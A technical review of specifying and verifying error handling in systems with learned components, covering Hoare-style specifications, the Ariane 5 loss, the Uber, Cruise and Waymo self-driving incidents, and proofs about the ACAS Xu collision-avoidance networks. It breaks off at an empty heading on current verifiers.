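# Specifying and verifying error handling in machine-learning systems: what exists and what is missing

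## What it takes to specify and prove error handling

Error handling is the part of a system's design that deals with problems such as a sensor that stops responding, a full disk, or a number too large for the memory set aside for it. In conventional software, programmers decide in advance which problems to expect and write code for each one. They can also write a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour that others can check the system against, and for some programs they can prove mathematically that the code meets it. The techniques behind such proofs are called formal methods. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces them to work by Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s and reports that they are now in industrial use for aircraft software.

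Conventional error handling starts from a signal that something has gone wrong, but with learned components that signal is often missing. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. It will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. A network that reads a smudged 3 as an 8 returns "8" with no exception or error code, and the program around it continues to run. Engineers therefore have to either create a signal or work without one.

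### From fault to failure

Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues define the usual terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programming mistake, a loose connector or a gap in the training data. An error is an incorrect value or state inside the system that can lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service itself departs from what it should be. If a loose connector leaves a zero in the variable that holds an aircraft's altitude, and the autopilot responds with an unwanted climb, the connector is the fault, the zero is the error, and the climb is the failure.

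Many faults never produce an error because the faulty line of code never runs, and many errors never produce a failure because a new value overwrites the bad one before anything reads it. The chain from fault to error to failure repeats from one level of a system to the next. For example, when an altimeter fails, its failure is a fault for the autopilot that uses it.

Error handling tries to keep an error from causing a failure, and it takes four steps. First, something must detect the error, such as a range check or a timeout. Next, something must signal it to a part of the program that can act, usually through an exception or an error code. The program must then respond, often by switching to a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour used when there is reason not to trust the main component. Finally, the system must recover by returning to a saved state, restarting a unit or continuing from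 a new state that is known to be good. The last three steps depend on detection, so the handler is never triggered by a silent error, which is a wrong output that arrives with no exception, error code or other signal.

### Writing the handling down

The basic notation for specifying a piece of code comes from Tony Hoare. The expression {P} S {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the code S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. This form allows only one way out of S, whereas real operations have several.

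John Goodenough's *Exception Handling: Issues and a Proposed Notation* (1975) treats an exception as a way to notify whoever invoked an operation of a condition. It separates cases where the inputs are unacceptable from cases where the operation cannot deliver an acceptable result. Flaviu Cristian's *Correct and Robust Programs* (1984) gives rules for proving properties of programs with exceptional exits. Each exit has its own postcondition and proof, so an exception becomes a permitted outcome within the specification.

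A function that reads an aircraft's altitude from a radio altimeter could have the following specification, where *h* is the true altitude and *r* is the value the function returns.

- Precondition: the altimeter is on and has passed its self-test.
- Normal exit: the function returns *r*, with |*r* − *h*| ≤ 10 m.
- Exit by the exception Timeout: the function returns no value, and the altimeter gave no reading within the allowed waiting time.

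Under this list, the function must not return a value that is 40 m off, return −1 and leave callers to guess that it signals an error, or return the last good reading as if it were new.

The caller has an obligation too, and it concerns time: after a Timeout it must switch to a fallback within half a second. Preconditions and postconditions are awkward for this, since they describe single moments before and after an operation. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, adds operators such as G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("at some later moment"). The formula G(timeout → F fallback) requires that a fallback follow every timeout. It contains no deadline, though, and a fallback that arrives an hour later satisfies it. Versions of the logic with clocks allow the bound as part of the operator:

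G(timeout → F≤0.5 s fallback)

Simpler formulas are in daily use. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks*, the problem set of a yearly competition between automatic verifiers, contains requirements on C programs such as G ! call(reach_error()). The exclamation mark means "not", so the formula requires that the program never call the function reach_error.

Proving the altitude specification takes three separate arguments, two of which concern the caller. The first, a control-flow analysis, must show that every path on which a Timeout can arrive leads to the fallback. The second, a timing analysis, must show that the fallback starts soon enough. If the caller checks for a Timeout every 0.1 s and the switching routine takes at most 0.05 s, the fallback starts within 0.15 s, well within the limit. The hard part is proving the bound on the routine's execution time, and tools exist for this. Urban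 and Miné describe the analyser aiT, which avionics firms run on compiled code to compute such a bound.

The 10 m bound remains to be proved. The postcondition refers to the true altitude *h*, but no variable in the program holds it, so engineers make an assumption about the hardware. Suppose the manufacturer has established that the raw reading is within 8 m of the true altitude whenever the altimeter's status bit reads "valid". Suppose also that the conversion to metres adds an error of at most 1 m. Then |*r* − *h*| ≤ 9 m, and the postcondition follows. This completes the proof, but it relies on the assumption about the altimeter, which is supported by physics and bench tests.

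### What proofs have achieved

A proof from a tool is worth having only if the tool is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can be sound, fully automatic, applicable to every program and always able to reach a verdict. Urban and Miné sort verification tools by which of these properties they give up. Some need human help, some handle only certain programs, and others are incomplete because they raise false alarms about correct programs or never finish. All of them are supposed to be sound, but in practice a tool may be sound only for part of a programming language, or only if numbers behave like ideal real numbers, or only if no two pointers refer to the same memory.

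In avionics, engineers close some of these gaps by combining tools so that one proves what another assumes. Frama-C checks individual C functions against their contracts, assuming that the code contains no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflow. Astrée, an analyser that can handle programs of a few million lines, proves that those problems are absent. CompCert, a formally verified compiler, then carries the results from source code to machine code, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour, which Astrée also checks. The current standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, accepts formal methods as part of certification and emphasises sound ones.

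The best-known proof of a working system is probably that of seL4, an operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof covers error handling as well as ordinary service, because the specification defines what the kernel does when a program passes it invalid arguments. The design simplifies error handling because each system call checks its arguments and permissions before changing anything, so there is nothing to undo if a check fails. The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct. It took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building the tools it needed.

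Few projects have that kind of budget, so it matters how much automatic tools can do. Java run-time exceptions, which cover errors such as division by zero and reading past the end of an array, are a good test. Oracle's official documentation, *Class RuntimeException*, classes them as unchecked, which means a method can let one escape without declaring it. The compiler therefore gives no warning, so a verifier has to check for them.

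The SV-COMP organisers tried out the problem in 2025 as a demonstration category of 673 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*) and made it a regular category the following year. Malte Mues, who works on one of the competing verifiers, originally proposed the requirement in *First draft of runtime error property*. His version said that no RuntimeException may be reachable during execution. He added that he was sure of the programs he had marked as violating it, but not of those he had marked as satisfying it. Violations are easier to establish because a single bad run proves one, whereas showing that a program satisfies the requirement means ruling out a bad run in every possible execution.

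SV-COMP (2026) lists 745 valid tasks in the category and a maximum score of 1,457. JBMC came first with 1,130 points, followed by JLiSA with 922, GDart with 754, SWAT with 542 and Java-Ranger with 343. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. These scores somewhat overstate the tools' ability, because in 712 of the 745 tasks the program is free of run-time exceptions. A verifier that answered "correct" every time without reading the code would score 368 points, more than Java-Ranger.

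The counts of wrong proofs are more informative than the ranking. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports 13 wrong proofs for JBMC, one for GDart and none for JLiSA across both of the competition's Java properties (the other concerns assertions written by programmers). JBMC solved 1,033 of the 1,731 tasks and JLiSA only 617. JBMC is a bounded model checker, so it explores program runs up to a fixed length and can miss what happens later, which may account for some of its wrong proofs. A user who wants assurance might well prefer JLiSA, even though it solves fewer tasks.

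The property is also modest, since it covers whether a certain kind of exception occurs but not what the program should do next.

### Signals that led to the wrong response

The first Ariane 5 flight shows why the missing clause matters. The rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which sends the main computer data on the rocket's motion. The system's software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Engineers had written the code for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded that limit.

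The conversion was in a part of the program that served no purpose after lift-off. When it failed, the processor detected the error and raised an exception. The unit then followed its specification by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting its processor down. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut itself down 72 milliseconds earlier because of the same number. The main computer interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

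According to the inquiry board, the designers had been thinking of random hardware faults. If one unit breaks by chance, switching it off and using the other is sensible. But a design fault affects both units. So a formal proof that the software responded to exceptions as specified would have succeeded without preventing the rocket from breaking up. A sound tool trying to prove that the software raised no exceptions would have failed at the conversion, unless the engineers had given it Ariane 4's velocities as an assumption.

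*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Ding Yuan and colleagues, 2014) suggests that Ariane 5 was not an isolated case. The study examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of those 48, the system went down because it mishandled a non-fatal error that the software had explicitly signalled. In about a third of the catastrophic cases, the handler was empty or only logged the error, caught far too broad a class of exceptions and aborted the whole system, or contained a comment such as "TODO" instead of a response. The team wrote a checker called Aspirator that looks for these patterns. In nine systems, it found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers then fixed or confirmed.

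The sample probably leans towards failures that leave a visible trail, because users can report those and developers can explain them. Still, it suggests that in conventional software, errors are often signalled but the response is wrong. In principle, developers can fix this with existing tools by specifying both the exceptional exit and the response, then checking the code against both.

### The same function with a neural network

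If we replace the radio altimeter with a downward-facing camera and a neural network that estimates altitude from the images, the specification stays the same.

Part of the proof still holds. If the camera comes loose and no picture arrives, the function raises Timeout, every path leads to the fallback, and the fallback starts within 0.15 s. But the argument for the 10 m bound fails. Over fresh snow, for example, the network might return 310 m when the aircraft is at 240 m. That value has the right type, is in a plausible range, and arrives on time. To raise an exception, the program would have to test whether |*r* − *h*| exceeds 10 m, which requires the true height *h*, the quantity the network is there to estimate.

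The program didn't have *h* in the first version either, but it had the assumption about the status bit, which tied the reading to the true altitude. Altimeters can also break that assumption and fail silently, but they have few ways of failing, and engineers have studied them. The corresponding assumption for the network would be that its output lies within 8 m of *h* for every image the camera could take from altitude *h*. Nobody knows how to describe that set of images, with its weather, seasons, shadows and dirt on the lens. A test score is a poor substitute. If the network comes within 10 m on 99% of a test set, that average doesn't show which images belong to the other 1%, and it carries over to real flights only as far as those flights resemble the test.

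Proofs about networks exist, and they use preconditions and postconditions much as Hoare did. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the usual form in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. It consists of a condition on the input, a condition on the output, and a search for an input that satisfies the first but produces an output that violates the second. The most common property is robustness, under which small changes to an input must not change the answer. For the altitude network, it might mean that altering every pixel by up to 1% moves the estimate by no more than 2 m. A verifier can check this because every quantity in the statement is available to the program. But a network whose estimates are 70 m too high on every picture can still pass, because robustness limits how much the estimate responds to irrelevant detail, not how far it is from the true altitude.

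Another option is to produce the missing signal with a run-time monitor, a program that watches a running system and reports when a stated condition fails. If the aircraft can climb or sink by at most 20 m per second, two estimates taken a tenth of a second apart should differ by no more than 2 m plus the permitted error of each reading, or 22 m in all. A jump of 70 m breaks this rule and can trigger the same exception as a lost camera, but a steady offset of 70 m, or one that builds up slowly, does not. The monitor therefore makes some silent errors detectable, but how many remain silent is an open question.

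Dolcetti and colleagues also caution that most research on verifying learned models covers only the model and not the system around it, although a system is only as safe as its weakest part and the interactions between its parts. They point out that the networks in the field's competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions.

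### Where the research lies, and four questions to put to it

The most recent map of this research comes from Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review that appeared in February 2026. Their search of four digital libraries for work from 2020 to June 2025 returned 916 papers, of which they kept 46. They sort these into eight families:

- reachability analysis, which computes all the outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs
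- methods based on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution
- integer programming, which puts the same sort of question to an optimiser
- model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model
- run-time verification, which includes monitors
- shielding, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions
- control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a controlled system inside a safe region
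- risk verification

Forty-six papers in five and a half years is not many, and the yearly number has stayed about level. Newcomb and Ochoa list scaling to large models and the shortage of real-world validation among the persistent gaps. The first four families mostly establish facts about a component before it runs. Only run-time verification, shielding and barrier functions deal much with what happens once something is going wrong. The scheme sorts papers by mathematical technique and has no category for what a system should do about an error.

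In their review, Newcomb and Ochoa searched for "large language model" but excluded hallucination, a language model's confident statement of something false and perhaps the most familiar silent error. They also excluded security, studies of autonomous systems in general, and any paper that did not mention formal methods or formal verification by name. That last rule probably removed most work on statistical guarantees and structured safety arguments, which are other ways of trying to establish what a learned component can be trusted to do. The count of 46 is therefore best read as the size of one approach.

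Approaches this different need common questions if anyone is to compare them, and four will do.

1. **What counts as an error?** For the altitude function it is a distance of more than 10 m from the truth. Where no program can test the real condition, designers put a testable one in its place, and it matters how far apart the two are.
2. **How does the system detect it?** A detector has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and it takes time.
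3. **What response does the specification require?** It may be a stop, a handover to a person, a simpler controller or a second attempt. Many specifications have nothing here, and Ariane 5's had the wrong thing.
4. **What is guaranteed, and on which assumptions?** The guarantee may cover every case, or a stated share of cases, or only the cases in a test. The assumptions need the same scrutiny as the proof, because a proof gives no protection once one of them is false. For the altimeter the critical one was a sentence about a status bit. For Ariane 5 it was that two identical computers would not fail together.

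## Self-driving cars that mishandled their own uncertainty

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log. The system reported no sensor failure, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and its rules for objects it could not identify kept the car driving towards her until it was too late to stop.

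### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It used the label to infer a likely goal (a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along it) and predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. If the path crossed the car's own, the car would slow down or steer around the object.

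| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
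| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds |

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman's label changed so often that the software kept discarding the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label held briefly, the software relied on the assumed goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

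The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer to the right of the pedestrian while she was walking to the right. That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

The last rule covered emergencies, which the software declared when avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator at that point. If the danger remained after one second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Hard braking was therefore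 unlikely, because a collision that already needs more than the permitted braking will usually need even more a second later.

Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. That fear had some basis. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind.

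When the one-second suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was only about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes nearly 27 m, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. The car had therefore already left what engineers call a recoverable state, one from which the available responses can still keep the system safe. During the suppression it slowed to 40.5 mph because it was approaching a planned right turn. At an average speed of 41.85 mph (18.7 m/s), it covered about 18.7 m of the remaining 22 m.

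### Three requirements the system lacked

A requirement in temporal logic could replace each rule. The deadlines below are illustrative, and the sign ∧ means "and".

**G(relabelled → history kept)** means that whenever the software changes an object's label, it must keep the object's earlier positions and use them in its next prediction. According to the log, the software broke this requirement 4.2 seconds before impact, several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds. Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the software could still have given more weight to the goal it assumed for the object. But at walking pace the pedestrian would have moved more than a metre sideways each second, which is hard to reconcile with a car driving along its lane.

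**G((other ∧ could enter path) → F≤0.5 s slowing).** If an object the software cannot identify could reach the car's path in time to be hit, the car must start slowing within half a second. "Could enter path" needs an assumed top speed for unknown objects, such as a brisk walking pace. The woman reached the car's path on foot, so the condition is true from 5.2 seconds before impact for any assumed speed at or above hers. The car should have been slowing by 4.7 seconds before impact, when it was about 90 m away and could have stopped with a deceleration of a little over 2 m/s², but its speed rose slightly.

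The rule G(emergency → F≤0.1 s (braking ∧ alert)) means that the car must start braking as hard as it is allowed to and alert the operator within 0.1 seconds of declaring an emergency. The emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact, so both were due by 1.1 seconds before impact. The car alerted the operator 0.9 seconds late and never started the required braking.

The third requirement alone would have made only a modest difference. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere in the low or middle thirties. The second requirement would have acted much earlier, but it is also the most likely to cause needless slowing, because a bin at the kerb might meet its condition too.

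A monitor could have checked all three requirements without knowing what the object was. Label changes, emergency declarations and brake commands are all events inside the program. The second requirement also needs the object's position, which lidar measures. No onboard monitor could have checked a requirement to label every pedestrian correctly, just as none could check the altitude network's 10 m bound. Each wrong label was a silent error, but the software could have detected the constant relabelling and treated it as a reason to slow down.

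These checks still rely on assumptions. To detect a label change, the software must match two detections to the same object. At 5.2 seconds it treated the lidar detection as a new object, so a monitor that looked only for label changes would have missed the first loss of history. The third requirement is only as reliable as the path prediction used to declare the emergency.

### The operator as fallback

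Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about 6 seconds before impact. She looked back at the road about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

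She had two jobs that a specification should keep separate. One was to respond when the software could not handle a situation. Even a good operator could hardly have done this, since the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. An engineering analysis of a different collision, which Cruise (2024) later filed with a Californian regulator, gives 2 to 3 seconds as a driver's typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night. An alert at the start of the suppression would therefore also have come too late.

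The operator's other job was to watch the road and spot dangers the software had missed. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian for the full 5.6 seconds and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But this safeguard depends on a person staying alert while a machine does nearly all the driving. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

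Uber had made the operator's job harder in autumn 2017, when it cut the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it should have taken this as a warning that it couldn't count on operators to pay attention.

### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to be able to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded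 a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber also restored the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which it had disabled in autonomous mode because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Braking can therefore prevent a collision even when the car cannot stop in time, but Uber's original rule made little use of this.

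In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Both this result and Volvo's come from the companies concerned, and Volvo's assumes ideal sensors. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those tests provide little evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

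### A safe manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors largely owned. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Although Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting her, what happened after the collision was avoidable.

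The car detected the collision and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact, but moved again almost immediately. Cruise's software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop or a less drastic manoeuvre, pulling over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software inferred from the object's tracked position just before contact. Lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the tracked position was wrong. The software recorded a side impact, so it had the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

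The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault requiring an immediate stop. The software had not registered that a person was under the car.

Cruise had a rule much like the one Uber lacked. After a collision, its software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, including objects it could not classify. Exponent found that the unstable labelling of the pedestrian therefore did not affect the car's response. The software treated the pedestrian as the right kind of object but got their location wrong, and pulling over is safe only if nobody is in front of or under the car.

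A better requirement would keep the car still after it hits anything other than a vehicle, until a sensor or a person has confirmed that the space around and beneath the car is clear. The software had the information to trigger this, since it had detected the collision and the rule about vulnerable road users was already in place. Confirming that the space is clear is harder, because the lidar was no longer detecting the pedestrian and the car might need a view that its sensors don't provide. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023.

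### When every car asks for help at once

Standing still can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first request confirmation from a remote human team. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

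The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The two accounts are compatible because one covers successful crossings and the other covers stalled cars.

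It is sensible for a single car to ask a person when it is unsure, but a fleet can send more requests than its remote staff can answer. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each send a request once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. About four people can handle the average load. If a power cut makes every car send a request once every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 50. Waymo declined to give the city its actual ratio of remote staff to cars at a hearing in March 2026, but any remote team sized for scattered, independent requests is vulnerable to an event that affects many cars at once. Ariane 5's backup computer failed for a similar reason, because the same fault disabled both units.

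Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that the stalled cars also blocked one another. Some may have needed to move before others could, which is hard to arrange if remote staff handle each car separately.

The cars seem to have lacked a workable response for when no answer comes. A specification could require that within, say, a minute of sending a request, a car has either received an answer or moved out of traffic. This would be demanding, because the car would sometimes have to move without the confirmation it had asked for. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had introduced a way of ranking urgent problems. Fewer requests shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks on doubtful crossings. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile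 depends on how often those checks caught a mistake, and Waymo gives no figure for this in its account.

### Deriving requirements from failures

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all revised their systems after something had gone wrong on a public road. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a way to do this deliberately, with failures found in simulation. They start from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

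D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D about the world hold, a system that behaves as specified in S should satisfy the requirements R. A failure is a realistic situation in which this is not true, so at least one of D, S and R needs to change.

To decide which, they use a goal model in a notation called KAOS. The goal model breaks a broad goal, such as safe crossing for pedestrians, into smaller goals for particular components and records the assumptions behind each. They treat failures that share a pattern as an obstacle, a condition that stops a goal from being met. In Tempe, one obstacle would be a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers can respond by changing the training data, the machine-learning model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and then they search for failures again.

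Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with a neural network that detects pedestrians and a conventional brake controller. An automated search varied the pedestrian's size, direction and clothing, as well as the weather. The network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, so small size became an obstacle. The team then compared several remedies:

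- A larger network raised the standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances. They blame slower processing, which is hard to credit, because the extra 1.6 milliseconds amounts to about 3 cm of travel at the Tempe car's speed.
- Retraining on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions in the previously failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Retraining on just 50 examples of failures barely helped.
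- Without any retraining, a new braking rule cut collisions with children from 100% to 8%. The car began to brake gently once the network was 30% confident that it saw a pedestrian, and braked fully above 85%.

They also revised the requirements to specify the visibility limits within which the system should work and how much braking it must deliver at each confidence level.

The new braking rule is the most relevant result for Tempe because it makes the car respond to uncertainty instead of waiting for a firm classification. But the evidence for it is thin. The 8% collision rate comes from 2 collisions in 25 runs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues give no figure for needless braking under the rule, the problem that led Uber to suppress its brakes.

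They also acknowledge that no outside stakeholders took part, that they grouped the failures by hand, and that they didn't compare their process with an ordinary requirements process. They don't claim that the cycle of finding and fixing failures will ever settle. The search can find only situations that someone has made it possible to generate. They mention a pedestrian falling as one that would need an extension, so without that extension the search would not have found the Cruise collision.

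## Proofs about a neural network: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

A proof covers every input in a region, including those that a search for failures never tried. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. The networks fit more easily into an aircraft's computer, but engineers can no longer read the advice entry by entry.

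Each network takes five numbers as its input:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which asks for no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

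### Two properties from 2017

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with a new algorithm, also called Reluplex. The third property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer. To make this checkable, they gave each input a range. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The algorithm proved the property for all 42 networks tested.

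The region is narrower than the description suggests, because at those speeds the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. At 1,800 feet apart, they are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 m sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but it does not show that the network gives good advice when the aircraft are 20,000 feet apart and a turn would still help.

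The eighth property concerns only the network for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". For inputs in a chosen region, the network should either repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input in that region for which the network advised something else.

Both properties have the same form. If *f* is the network, X a region of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs, the claim is:

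for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

X is the precondition and Y the postcondition. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The building block of the ACAS Xu networks is a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

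y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

This is the most basic form of bound propagation. The result is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because 2 is more than 1.5. The method treats the two neurons (the units that each compute one ReLU) as if both could reach 1 at once, but whenever one is positive the other is zero, so the true maximum of *y* is 1.

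Branch and bound removes the slack by dividing the problem. In the half of the region where x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, while x₂ − x₁ is never positive, so the second ReLU returns 0 and *y* ≤ 1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* never exceeds 1, which proves the claim that it never exceeds 1.5.

A verifier can return "proved", "violated" or "unknown". For the claim *y* ≤ 1.5, it returns "unknown" with intervals alone and "proved" after the split. For the claim *y* ≤ 0.8, it returns "violated", because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give *y* = 1. "Unknown" means only that the method was too coarse or ran out of time.

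Today's best tools use a tighter kind of bound propagation, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, a straight line that lies on or above the ReLU curve. If we use this line for both neurons, then

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, giving the exact maximum without any split. In larger networks, the verifier usually has to split, because each line leaves some slack and the slack builds up over the layers.

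Splitting into cases makes verification slow. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and if each could be on or off independently, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Within a small input region, most neurons stay on or stay off, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. Because the network has only five inputs, the verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes, which would be impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. But Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

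### What current verifiers can do

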